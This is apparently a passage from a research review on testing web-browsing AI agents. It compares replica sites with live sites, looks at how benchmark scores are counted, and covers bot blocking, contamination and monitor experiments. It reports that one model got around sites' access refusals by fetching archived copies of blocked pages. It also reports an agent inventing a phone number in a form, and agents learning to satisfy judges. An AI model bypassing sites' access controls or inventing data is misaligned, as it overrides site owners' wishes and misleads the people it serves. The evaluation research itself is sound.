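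Coding agents often build websites with missing or broken features. *Vision2Web* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build websites from visual designs, finds that they usually reproduce homepages reasonably well but do worse on later pages, where components are missing and links are broken. They also tend to implement the common path and leave out boundary cases. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a project that trains computer-use agents partly on synthetic sites, reports that the first version of a clone typically has dead buttons, missing edge cases and inconsistent state changes. Several rounds of human review then improve it.

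*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation from images and other media, warns that judging generated sites mainly by their rendered appearance biases the field towards sites that look correct.

Missing boundary cases can also distort oversight experiments. For example, WebAnything's copy of the Cambridge Dictionary shows no explicit message when someone looks up a word that does not exist. An agent that misspells a word and anyone supervising it therefore get less warning than they would on the real site. A supervisor's low detection rate could then be partly due to the replica.

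### Defects that builders miss

In WebHarbor's pilot, 13 of 26 sites had visual defects and 14 had functional defects. At least one site must have had both, so between 14 and 26 sites had some defect. Human reviewers readily identified these problems, which coding agents had often overlooked. The counts describe sites before WebHarbor's full review process, so they are probably a better guide to unreviewed replicas than to the published collection.

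In WebAnything's records, the independent checker passed 56 of the 219 builder approvals, failed 139 and could not settle 24 because the source site blocked access. Only 39 of the failures are based on well-supported discrepancies, so the share of wrong approvals could be from about 18% to 63%. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the paired reports often covered different versions.

Simple availability checks can miss failures as serious as a blank homepage. All 244 WebAnything sites returned a success code and a homepage screenshot, but the screenshots for United Airlines and the AI company Cohere were blank. The team reviewed 113 of the 244 sites further and found no confirmed anomaly in 70 of those, but did no additional review of the remaining 131 sites.

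The human ratings for VeriEnv look much better. The students who checked its tasks also tested a small sample of its sites, and Chae and colleagues report how often each function worked:

| Function | Worked correctly |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 100% |
| Forms | 100% |
| Login | 95% |
| Signup | 94% |
| Filters | 88% |
| Search | 81% |

Search and filtering, the two functions that a shopping agent needs most, are also the weakest. If their faults were independent, both would work on about 71% of sites (0.81 × 0.88).

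The students also gave the sites an average of 4.7 out of 5 for appearance. Their rating instructions included a link to the replica, a task and its checking code, but no link to the original. The top grade required a layout that resembled a real website and had almost no visual faults. The ratings therefore measure whether VeriEnv produces a convincing website rather than whether it reproduces a particular one. The project also failed to complete 39 of 136 candidate sites, so the high average partly reflects which sites could be finished.

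### Content and the size of a catalogue

*WebHarbor* compares the amount of material in its sites with that in three other collections of synthetic sites. The figures are averages per site.

| Collection | Page routes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Infinity | 8.8 | 0 |
| CUA-Gym | 14.3 | 0.6 |
| AutoWebWorld | 21.9 | 79.4 |
| WebHarbor | 37.3 | 1,319.9 |

A route is an address pattern, and one route can display every product in a shop. The route count therefore indicates how many kinds of page a site has, but the number of records is a better measure of how much there is to search. The final build prompt in *WebHarbor* sets a target of roughly 50 to 200 main items per site (such as products or homes) in 5 to 15 categories.

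Other replicas have even less content. On VeriEnv's copy of a pet adoption site, filtering for cats returns two results. On its copy of Discogs, a music database, the first trending release is "Open-architected maximized Local Area Network" by the Chavez Trio. Yuan and colleagues avoid such filler by collecting images, product details and news text from live websites. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) uses a larger test shop, with 10,000 products in 19 categories. The items its simulated customers want are always in stock, so an agent that reports no match is always wrong, whereas on a real shop it might be right.

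The earlier kettle task, with its conditions on capacity, rating and delivery, shows how a shop's size affects a task. Suppose that one product in 500 is a kettle, that 15% of kettles meet all three conditions, and that 40% fail exactly one. A shop with 500 products would have only one kettle, so a builder who follows WebHarbor's rules has to add some, perhaps two that meet all three conditions and five that fail exactly one.

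Suppose the agent looks at the first 20 kettles in the shop's default order and buys the cheapest one that qualifies. If that order is unrelated to price, the chance that the right kettle is among them is 20 divided by the number of kettles, or 100% if there are 20 or fewer. The figures below are invented.

| Products | Kettles | Meet all conditions | Fail exactly one | Chance that the right kettle is in the first 20 |
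|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (kettles planted) | 7 | 2 | 5 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 3 | 8 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 800 | 1% |
| 5,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The agent behaves identically in every row, but an experimenter would conclude from the two smaller shops that it searches well enough, and from the larger ones that it hardly ever finds the best product.

Large shop catalogues are hard to search because their listings are messy as well as numerous. An agent looking for the cheapest suitable kettle can sort by price. If 15% of kettles qualified and price were unrelated to the other conditions, the first suitable one would be about seventh in the list, however large the shop. But in real shops, cheap kettles are more likely to be small or badly rated, a search for "kettle" also returns lids and descaling sachets, and some sellers enter the wrong capacity. A replica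 enlarged by adding more clean records would therefore reproduce only part of the difficulty.

Several studies support parts of this example. *CAVEAT* (2026), which tests shopping agents on sites designed to steer them, finds that in failed runs the agent often chooses an acceptable product after comparing only a few visible options. This lowers performance most when the best product takes a deep search to find. In *WebMall* (2025), a benchmark with several shops, both models' best scores were lower for finding the cheapest offer than for finding a specific product. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), which compares ways for agents to access shops, finds that most wrongly accepted products are near misses, such as a two-piece memory kit instead of a single stick of the same capacity.

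*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) comes closest to testing scale directly. In its simulated market, agents shop for consumers, and researchers varied the number of search results an agent received. With 100 results instead of three, the benefit to consumers fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, the model with the smallest decline. This is evidence that more options can lead to worse choices. But the researchers suspect that their market's design contributed to the decline, and searching 100 results is still much easier than searching a shop with millions of products.

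The size of a shop also affects how well a monitor can check an agent's choices. On the 500-product shop, the record of a run can include a page listing every kettle, so the monitor can check whether the agent chose the cheapest. On the largest shop, the record might cover only 20 of 10,000 kettles. The monitor can still see that a chosen kettle is too small, but not whether a cheaper one existed. Success on a small replica is therefore better evidence that a monitor can catch a wrong size on a large site than that it can catch a missed cheaper option.

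### What replicas leave out

Researchers have measured some differences between replicas and real sites, but have only acknowledged many others. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark with self-hosted sites in ten domains, lists changing content, session-dependent behaviour, personalised recommendations and connections to outside services among the things its sites lack. It adds that invented data may miss the long tail of unpopular items, the natural correlations between attributes, and gradual change over time. These warnings are reasonable, since they come from people who know the sites, but the paper does not measure the differences it lists.

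The evidence for the main omissions is uneven:

- Interactive maps and real-time data: WebHarbor's simplified versions show that there is a gap but not how much it changes agents' results.
- Personalisation: Xie and colleagues ran into this by accident. The live Weather.com homepage adapted itself to Hong Kong, while WebAnything's copy showed New York. They recorded the visual difference but did not test its effect on agents.
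- Advertising: *CAVEAT* moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results and kept the request, catalogue and product details the same. This isolates the effect of placement within a replica. It doesn't measure how much advertising replicas lack compared with real shops.
- Links to other sites: Replicas that run without internet access can't follow links to outside sites. In the audit, VeriEnv's New York weather page also returned a server error because it depended on an outside service. That is one observed failure, and it gives no idea of how common the problem is.
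- Other users acting at the same time: Xie and colleagues' interaction tests cover things that one user does, such as searching, submitting a form or saving a change. They offer no evidence about competing users.

Replicas could make human approval look safer than it is because they have no other users. On a real hotel site, someone else might take the last room while a supervisor considers whether to approve the booking, and the agent may then choose a different room that the supervisor never approved. This can't happen on a replica because nobody else can take the room.

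## What happens when agents are tested on live sites

Live sites include what replicas leave out, but they change without notice and block some agents, so live benchmarks lose tasks over time. Research groups handle lost tasks differently, and those choices can change an agent's score by more than the gap between agents' scores.

### Live benchmarks and their scores

WebVoyager (2024) has 643 tasks on 15 well-known sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. One task asks for a vegetarian lasagne recipe that uses zucchini and has at least four stars. The original agent completed 57% of the tasks when given screenshots, and several developers later reported more than 80% for their own agents.

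Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks across 136 sites. Yuan and colleagues cite two results for Browser Use, an open-source web agent. It scored about 90% on WebVoyager in its developers' evaluation but 30% on Online-Mind2Web, where people judged the runs. The sites and the judging both differed, so the drop cannot be attributed to either alone. The 30% result is from 2025, and agents have improved since. By April 2026, *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues) described the best models as close to saturating short tasks on single sites.

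Researchers assembled 200 long tasks that take an agent across several live sites. One asks for a spreadsheet of exactly ten New York knee surgeons whose own profile pages mention the required operations. Ninety of the tasks are based on volunteers' browsing histories, the researchers wrote 30, and a language model drafted 80 from human-written examples. A judge checks about six requirements per task, and a run fully succeeds only if it meets all of them.

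| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |

Newer models have come out since, so these are probably no longer the best scores. The scores on hard tasks are also low partly because the harness stopped every agent after 100 steps. Opus 4.6 reached that limit on 39% of tasks and completed many more when Jang and colleagues allowed it 200 steps. A 100-step run takes about half an hour and costs about $2.50, so each pass through the benchmark can take 100 hours of machine time and cost $500.

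### Tasks that expire or meet a block

Yuan and colleagues also cite two measurements of how quickly tasks go out of date. WebCanvas, a project on testing agents online, found that 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks had expired within a year. A later study found that nearly half of the original tasks were outdated within two years. A steady loss of 12% a year would remove only 23% in two years (1 − 0.88²), so either the loss sped up or the two groups used different samples or definitions.

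In *WebHarbor*'s experiments, 22% of WebVoyager tasks were outdated, and bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The blocking rate depends on the set-up as well as the benchmark, because sites block some browsers and networks more often than others.

Suppose an experimenter runs an agent on 300 tasks and sites block 114 of them, or 38%. If the agent solves 112 of the remaining 186, its score is 60% when the experimenter drops the blocked tasks and 37% when they count as failures. The first figure estimates how well the agent works on sites that let it in, and the second estimates how often a customer with this set-up would get a result. Both are valid, but a report that gives only one of them without the rule for counting blocked tasks is nearly useless for comparison.

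Dropping tasks also makes the score less precise. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a score, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of tasks. For a 60% success rate it rises from 2.8 points with 300 tasks to 3.6 points with 186. If two agents had independent sets of runs, they would need to differ by about 8 points in the first case, and 10 in the second, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Giving both agents the same tasks narrows this margin, but on live sites one agent may meet a block that the other doesn't.

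A larger problem is that sites don't block tasks at random. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested access to 555 merchant sites with two automated clients that openly identified themselves, one of them a browser with no visible window. At 105 sites (18.9%), neither client could read the home page. The rate was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail and 43% for travel, although the travel group had only 35 sites.

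The following invented figures show how uneven blocking can distort a score.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Blocked | Left | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and travel | 150 | 90 | 60 | 40% |
| Looking up reference material | 150 | 24 | 126 | 70% |

The agent again scores 60% on the 186 tasks that remain. It would have scored lower, 55%, if every site had let it in, because the blocks removed mostly tasks it was bad at. The standard error does not account for this bias. An experimenter who knows nothing about the blocked tasks can say only that the agent's success rate across all 300 would be between 37%, if it failed every blocked task, and 75%, if it solved them all. This bias is especially unhelpful for research on oversight, because the tasks most likely to be blocked involve spending money, where a supervisor has most reason to pay attention.

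Benchmark maintainers can handle obsolete tasks in at least two ways. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) promise to replace each obsolete task in *WebRetriever*, a live benchmark with 1,550 tasks on 800 sites, with a new one of matching difficulty. They grade difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, which may not match what an agent finds hard. Maintainers can also delete the task and recalculate every earlier score without it. This keeps old and new scores comparable, but it shrinks the benchmark and requires every group to publish its results task by task.

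### Why published WebVoyager scores are hard to compare

Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) recommend the second of these repairs in *Emergence WebVoyager*. Two annotators examined all 643 WebVoyager tasks, and the team compared how other groups had used them.

| Agent | Tasks used | Who judged success | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WebVoyager agent | 643 | People and an automatic judge | 57% |
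| Agent-E | 643 | People | 73.2% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic judge, with people rechecking failures | 89% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic judge | 85.8% |
| Project Mariner (Google) | Undisclosed number removed | Three people per task | 83.5% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | Undisclosed number removed | Undisclosed | 87% |

Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them difficult but possible. If all 55 counted as failures, the score would fall from 89% to about 81%. The rechecking also covered only failed runs, which can inflate a score. If 80 of 100 runs truly succeed and an automatic judge is wrong about one run in five, it wrongly fails 16 of the successes and passes four of the failures. Rechecking only the failed runs corrects the 16 errors but misses the other four, so the agent scores 84%.

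Other differences are harder to correct afterwards. Skyvern's developers changed a request for a five-star recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. More than 75 tasks had fixed dates that have since passed, and most groups did not explain how they updated the dates. Reaching a date eight months away on a calendar can take many more clicks than reaching one next week. Location also matters because the sports site ESPN can hide ice hockey from its home page in some countries, and European visitors get cookie banners. Only the reports on Agent-E and one other agent stated where the tests ran.

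The revised benchmark has 535 tasks. Each task specifies the site the agent must use, and a script sets the dates relative to the day of the test. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and the experimenter may retry a run after an outage or a block but never after the agent's mistake. Two reviewers judged each run against written criteria and agreed 95.9% of the time.

Under these rules, Operator completed 68.6% of tasks, ranging from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. OpenAI had reported 87% overall. The gap is too large to be chance, but OpenAI's figure wasn't necessarily 18 points too high, because the tasks changed as well as the rules. About 15% of the original tasks were easy enough to answer from memory or with a simple search. If Operator had solved all of those, removing them would lower its 87% to about 85%. If it then failed every one of the harder tasks, which make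 up about 10% of the new set, it would score about 76%. The remaining 8 points or so must have other causes, which could include the requirement to use the named site, stricter marking, the tasks that OpenAI left out, or changes to Operator and the sites between the two tests. Akkil and several of the others also work for Emergence AI, the company behind Agent-E, so they were marking a competitor's product.

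### Failures that belong partly to the site

The Emergence rules try to remove the site's contribution to failure by letting people past CAPTCHAs. ClawBench, the live benchmark of purchases and applications, leaves it in. Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and gave each one or more causes:

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Bot detection | 8 |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 |
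| Stuck at login or signup | 5 |
| Wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Lost in a loop on a changing page | 3 |
| Invented information in a form | 2 |

If these 26 failures are typical of all 102 of Sonnet 4.6's failures, bot detection accounts for about 31 of the 102, or 30%. Excluding those tasks would raise its score from 33% to roughly 42%.

Even when a site blocks an agent as a bot, the agent's behavior is partly responsible. People completed all 153 tasks in the same recording environment. The agents left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with about 200 for people, and never moved the mouse in a continuous path. A different harness could change this behavior.

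To separate the site's contribution from the agent's, De Valois-Franklin and colleagues reverse the usual design, keeping the shopping task and the method of reading pages fixed while comparing merchants. In four detailed cases, three large merchants refused to show their offer pages to clients that identified themselves. An ordinary browser, operated by an AI assistant while a person approved each step, could read all three. The study did not test a client that concealed its identity, so it can't show that self-identification caused the refusals.

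Even when agents could open a site, they often could not confirm that an offer met the buyer's conditions. None of the four merchants published enough information to do so. One resort's page listed a nightly rate that included a compulsory charge but gave no information about tax, so no reader could tell whether the stay fitted the budget. In a larger automated check of 330 online shops, one of the clients could establish the full price at only 18. That count is rough, because an AI model that reviewed a sample of verdicts on prices and other terms agreed with 62% of them, and the errors mostly made shops look less informative than they were.

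Suppose an agent is told to spend no more than $200 in total, and the site shows $185 before an unstated tax. Buying would require a guess, so a careful assistant might well stop, but a benchmark that expects a purchase would record that as a failure. The unknown tax is a bigger problem for an experiment on monitors, because the experimenter needs to know whether flagging the purchase would be correct. The builder of a replica knows because they chose the tax, but on the live site there may be no answer until the final checkout page or until the charge appears. Reliably catching overspending on a replica therefore shows that a monitor can compare a known total with a limit, which is only part of the job on a real shop.

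### Blocking the final request

ClawBench prevents real purchases by blocking the final request. The software recognises that request by its address pattern, type and required fields, which the researchers take from a person's run of the same task. When an agent's browser tries to send a matching request, the software saves the contents and blocks it. This worked in all 153 human runs.

It gives less certainty about the agents' runs than the design suggests. The published success rates for the eight models add up to about 215 passes in 1,224 runs, but only 111 runs triggered the block, so at least 104 of the passes, nearly half, have no captured final request. The marking rules allow this. For instance, an agent can pass if it completes every step up to a phone check that it has no way to complete. In such cases a judge decides the verdict by reading the record, as on most other live benchmarks.

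The block can also trigger too early. On the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, Sonnet 4.6 had put suitable products in the basket and was typing the delivery address when the run ended. The shop's checkout software had already sent a request that matched the stored pattern, although the street, city and phone number were empty. Zhang and colleagues present this as an agent failing to commit to the last step. But they also say that intercepting a request ends a run, so their own software may have stopped the agent before it could finish.

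Qwen 3.5 followed Sonnet 4.6 with 26.1%, and GLM-5 scored 24.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%, largely because it stopped early. It used the browser only four times in a typical run and ended 85 of its 153 runs itself. On Odysseys, where agents mostly look things up, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.6. The two live tests ranked these models differently, but they used different tasks and harnesses, so the cause is unclear. Whether a replica's ranking matches the ranking on live sites can therefore depend on which live test is used for comparison.

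Blocking the final request also prevents the events that could follow it, such as a declined card or a confirmation with the wrong date. Experimenters can use the method to study approval, since the captured request contains exactly what a supervisor would be approving, but not to study whether the agent or its supervisor notices a mistake afterwards and cancels in time. ClawBench also doesn't show whether agents consult people at the right moments, because its instructions give them full permission and forbid them to ask for confirmation.

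### Answers that are already online

An agent on the live web can also reach pages about the benchmark it is taking. Jang and colleagues have published their tasks and marking criteria, and Zhang and colleagues have published records of agents' runs, including step-by-step material on tasks that some models completed. Publication lets others check the work, but a search for an unusual task could then return its solution. A model may also have learned the answer in training, which blocking websites during the test cannot prevent.

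Akkil and colleagues warn about contamination but don't measure how often agents find published answers during a run. The easy 15% of WebVoyager tasks indicates how much an agent could score with little or no browsing. One of these tasks asked for the men's 100-metre world record. The audit replaced it with a question about the earnings target in a 2023 Adobe press release. The new answer is harder to guess, but it is also fixed and public, so later models may know it without browsing.

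Fixed answers make tests easier to mark. Dong and colleagues require them for tasks in which an agent must extract information, so that results stay reproducible. However, a leaked answer also stays correct indefinitely. Leaks matter much less for a task about today's cheapest flight, but somebody has to find the right answer again on the day of each test. Tasks that change something, such as filling in a form, are harder to cheat on because an agent that knows what the completed form should contain must still fill it in. A published run could still show the agent which steps to follow.

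Experimenters can block the benchmark's own pages and search the records for visits to copies of them. On a replica without internet access, they only have to worry about what the model learned in training.

### People and companies outside the experiment

The volunteers who supplied browsing histories for Odysseys consented, but the businesses whose sites the agents visited and those businesses' other customers did not. Jang and colleagues limit possible harm by choosing tasks with little effect on others, such as searching and comparing, and by avoiding purchases and form submissions.

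ClawBench's tasks include job applications, reviews and rental enquiries, so if the block failed, an agent could waste a recruiter's time or publish a false opinion. One run on a charity's site contained an invented phone number, but the judge still passed it. Zhang and colleagues checked the 177,687 other data-sending requests that their agents made and found none that completed an irreversible action. But de Valois-Franklin and colleagues warn that seemingly harmless steps can reserve scarce stock, create customer records or trigger messages. An agent that abandons a checkout could briefly keep the last ticket from a buyer. Tracking and advertising services received 57% of the requests that Zhang and colleagues checked, so advertisers may have paid to show ads to agents.

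Researchers disagree most about what an agent should do when a site tries to block bots. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues record every barrier and never try to pass one. The Emergence rules let a person solve a CAPTCHA because Akkil and colleagues think it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect an agent to do so. In ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues instruct the judge that a blocked agent should try to solve the CAPTCHA and that it fails if it cannot. They also state that nobody should use their materials to get around bot defences, which is hard to reconcile with that rule.

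Agents also find ways around sites' refusals without being told to. When sites returned an access error, Opus 4.6 sometimes fetched an old copy of the page from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. Jang and colleagues describe this as a strength in one part of their paper and as a potential for misuse in another. Researchers running an oversight experiment have to decide beforehand whether this behavior is allowed, because that determines whether a monitor that flags it is correct or raising a false alarm.

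### The legal position

The law is unsettled on whether an automated agent may use a commercial site against the owner's wishes. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a dispute between a retailer and the developer of a shopping agent that worked inside its users' own accounts. The retailer had won an injunction against the agent, but a federal appeals court in the US lifted it in August 2026. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to have the agent identify itself as an AI. The injunction was a temporary order that applied while the case continued, so lifting it didn't establish that the agent's conduct was lawful.

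The ruling also offers researchers limited reassurance, because that agent acted for real customers, while ClawBench's agents act for an invented person with a fake credit card. A site's terms may forbid false details or automated use even where they allow a customer to get help from software. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated visitors should avoid, but following it is not the same as having permission.

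Testing with the site's permission is safest, and de Valois-Franklin and colleagues recommend it where possible. But it introduces a bias, since the companies that agree are probably friendlier to agents than those that refuse. A company that knows about the test may also let the agent through defences that would normally stop it.

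## The same agents run on replicas and on real sites

The live and replica scores so far came mostly from different agents doing different tasks, so the difference between them is little evidence of how the setting affects performance. Running the same agents in both settings gives the most direct evidence. *WebHarbor* reports such a comparison between the 15 live sites in the WebVoyager benchmark and WebHarbor's replicas of them.

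### Four agents in two settings

Two of the four agents use Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in its 235B and 4B versions, which have 235 billion and 4 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). The third uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The fourth is Orchard-4B, a small browsing agent from *Orchard* (2026), an open-source project for training agents.

| Agent | Live WebVoyager | Replicas of the same sites | Difference in points | Live score as a share of replica score |
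|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 | 84% |

The four agents rank in the same order in both settings. Two unrelated rankings of four agents would match one time in 24, so this is decent evidence that the rankings are related, which hardly anyone doubts. The larger Qwen model would probably beat the smaller one on almost any browsing test. Orchard-4B's lead over a model nearly 60 times its size is less obvious, and it also held in both settings.

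The gaps between agents differed a lot between live sites and replicas. Qwen3-VL-235B led GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on live sites and 1.7 on replicas, while GPT-5.1 led the small Qwen model by 3.3 points on live sites and 11.9 on replicas. If each test had about 640 tasks, chance would typically move the gap between two agents by 2 to 3 points. Several of these leads are so small in one setting or the other that they can't be trusted, and a second set of runs might well have produced only four or five matching pairs.

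Robotics researchers face the same problem when they compare simulated and real trials, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses three measures. Spearman's correlation compares only the ranks, and is 1 here. Mean maximum rank violation penalises each wrongly ordered pair by the gap between their real scores, and is 0 here. Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves, and *WebHarbor* reports 0.80. With only four agents, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in five. None of the three measures changes if every replica score rises by 20 points, so assessing level transfer also requires the differences between replica and real scores.

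If a monitor raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 5 points in both settings, GPT-5.1 would move from third place to first on the replicas, with 79.7%, but would stay third on live sites, with 60.9%. An experimenter who looked only at the replica ranking would overrate what the monitor achieved, even though its effect was the same size in both settings.

*WebHarbor* attributes the agents' higher scores on replicas to fewer problems with changed content and restricted access. If those problems had spoiled the same share of each agent's otherwise successful runs, every agent's score would have been lower on the live sites by the same proportion. Orchard-4B's score was 6% lower and GPT-5.1's was 25% lower. Sites may have blocked GPT-5.1 more often, or GPT-5.1 may have handled the same pages worse, but the total scores can't distinguish these explanations.

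*WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, reports a smaller comparison with similar results. GPT-5 scored 48.3% on replicas and 31.4% on 70 tasks on real sites, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% and 24.3%, and GPT-4o scored 3.4% and 5.7%. The agents again ranked in the same order on both, but with just three agents that could easily be chance, and GPT-5's lead over Gemini on the real sites was only five tasks. The real-site tasks were written separately, so they may have been harder.

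### How closely the runs matched

The four-agent comparison covers the same sites but not necessarily the same tasks. *WebHarbor*'s builders were told to reuse WebVoyager's tasks where they applied and then add others. The choice of tasks can affect scores far more than the setting does. The small Qwen model scored 62.8% on these replicas but only 19.7% on a separate set of 306 replica tasks, which includes the logins and saved changes that WebVoyager almost entirely lacks. That 43-point drop is about four times the same model's drop between replica and live site.

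The marking probably differed too. According to the project's evaluation protocol, a GPT-4.1 judge marks WebVoyager runs from the screenshots and the final answer, while a verifier marks replica runs. *WebHarbor* also had another judge mark the runs on its 306-task test set. In all 12 combinations of model and harness, this judge's pass rate was higher than the verifier's, by 0.3 to 12.7 points. If the WebVoyager judge also passes more runs than a verifier would, using one standard for both settings would widen the gap between replica and live scores.

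It is also unclear whether the four-agent comparison includes blocked runs. Two of its four live scores, 52.6% and 74.1%, appear again in a second *WebHarbor* table, which excludes invalid runs such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA. If the comparison also excludes them, blocking can't explain much of the gap.

The second table cites *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) for both scores, but in that paper 74.1% is the score of its own agent, OpenWebRL-4B, not Orchard-4B. This could be a coincidence or a labelling mistake. Which agent earned the score matters because Yang and colleagues trained OpenWebRL-4B on live websites, which would be a simple explanation for why it loses the least there.

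In both of these small comparisons, the agents ranked in the same order on replicas and real sites, but their scores and the gaps between them mostly differed. Because the replica and live runs were not fully matched, it is impossible to tell how much of the change in scores came from the sites.

### WebShop's agents on Amazon and eBay

Another way to test transfer is to train an agent on a replica and check whether it also improves on live sites. *WebShop* (2022) did this before today's general-purpose agents existed. In its replica shop, an agent received an instruction such as "find white blackout shades, 66 inches by 66" and was scored on the product it chose.

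The researchers compared a fixed rule, which used the instruction as its search query and bought the first result, with two trained agents. One agent learned by imitating people, and the other also learned by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). All three attempted 100 instructions each on Amazon and eBay without further training, and the researchers marked every attempt by hand.

| Shopper | Replica | Amazon | eBay |
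|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| People (average) | 50% | 65% | 40% |

The trained agents did about as well on Amazon as on the replica. People scored 15 points higher on Amazon. The fixed rule did almost twice as well there, probably because Amazon's search engine is better than the replica's. So a replica can match a live site for one kind of shopper and badly understate the success of another. With 100 attempts, chance typically moves a score of this size by about 4 points, so the small differences between the two trained agents could easily be chance.

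*WebShop* also gives partial credit for each requirement a product meets, and these scores provide an early example of effect transfer. The next table shows the effect of adding reinforcement learning.

| Change in score | Replica | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +2.5 | +4.4 | +4.1 |
| Choosing options such as size and colour | −6.3 | −6.7 | −12.8 |

On the replica, reinforcement learning cut the agent's average run from 9.4 steps to 4.8. The agent matched products' general attributes better but their options worse. Attribute matching also improved and option matching also worsened on both live sites, even though the search engine and the products were different. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to study an intervention on a replica, although the sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction.

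These agents chose from a list of available clicks, so they probably avoided many of the problems that disrupt agents working from screenshots. This makes the result weaker evidence about current agents.

### Training on replicas against training on live sites

*WebHarbor* compares training on replicas with training on live sites more directly. Yang and colleagues had trained a small Qwen model on 412 successful browsing runs by a larger model, then improved it by reinforcement learning on live sites. *WebHarbor* started from the same partly trained agent and used the same learning method and type of judge, but on replicas.

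In this method, the agent attempts each task several times and a judge gives each attempt a reward *R*. Training then strengthens or weakens the actions in attempt *i* according to

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − average reward for the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If success earns 1 and failure 0, and two of five attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.22 and each failure −0.82. This weighting works best when the attempts differ only in what the agent did. Replicas nearly meet that condition because every attempt starts from the same seeded database. On a live site, an outage could turn a good attempt into a failure and teach the agent to avoid the right actions. Yang and colleagues built a harness that retries failed page loads and separates the site's failures from the agent's, which should reduce the problem.

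The results on two live benchmarks and two replica benchmarks were as follows.

| Agent | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena (replica) | WebHarbor test set (replica) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% | 29.1% |
| Trained on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% | 19.7% |
| Trained on replicas | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

The replica-trained agent scored highest on both live benchmarks, although it practised on only 123 sites and the live-trained agent practised on 704. Its lead on Online-Mind2Web is small enough to be chance. Its 7.1-point lead on WebVoyager is too large to be chance, but *WebHarbor* copied the other two agents' live scores from the earlier paper, so the sites and the set of valid tasks may have changed between the evaluations. On Online-Mind2Web, only 139 of the 300 tasks were valid for all three agents,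 and 128 of those were requests for information. On those 128, the replica-trained agent beat its starting point by 15.1 points, compared with 23.4 in the table.

The two live benchmarks also differ in whether the agent had trained on copies of their sites. No WebVoyager site appeared in the replica training, so that score measures transfer to unfamiliar sites. All 123 training replicas copy sites that Online-Mind2Web uses, although the tasks were new. The agent gained about as much on the unfamiliar sites (21.0 points) as on the sites whose replicas it had trained on (23.4 points), which suggests that it mostly learned general browsing skills.

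The replica results are harder to explain. The live-trained agent got worse at both replica benchmarks. Its score also fell from 21.2% to 16.8% on a version of WebArena in which agents have to log in themselves. The replica-trained agent gained more than 20 points on live sites but only 0.9 points on new tasks from its own collection of replicas.

The scoring method may be part of the reason. GPT-4.1 judged the attempts during both kinds of training, and model judges also score both live benchmarks, while verifiers scored the replica tests. An agent can learn to write final answers that satisfy a judge without doing more of the task. But scoring can't be the whole reason, because the live-trained agent's score also fell on the WebHarbor test set, from 35.5% to 25.7%, when a judge scored the runs. The live tasks mostly ask for information, and many of the replica tasks require saved changes,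 so training on live sites may have improved searching but weakened other skills.

The setting, the marking and the type of task all change together in this comparison, which is a problem that matters for oversight. The results are good evidence that practice on replicas can help an agent on live sites, but much weaker evidence about tasks with consequences, such as bookings and payments, because the live benchmarks contain so few of them.

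### Other training results

Chae and colleagues trained two small models on successful runs from 97 of their recreated sites and tested them on 220 live Online-Mind2Web tasks. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 13.2% to 20.5%, and that of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B rose from 11.4% to 24.6%. Training the Llama model on an existing collection of agent data instead brought it to 24.1%, one task fewer, though Chae and colleagues think this collection overlaps with the benchmark.

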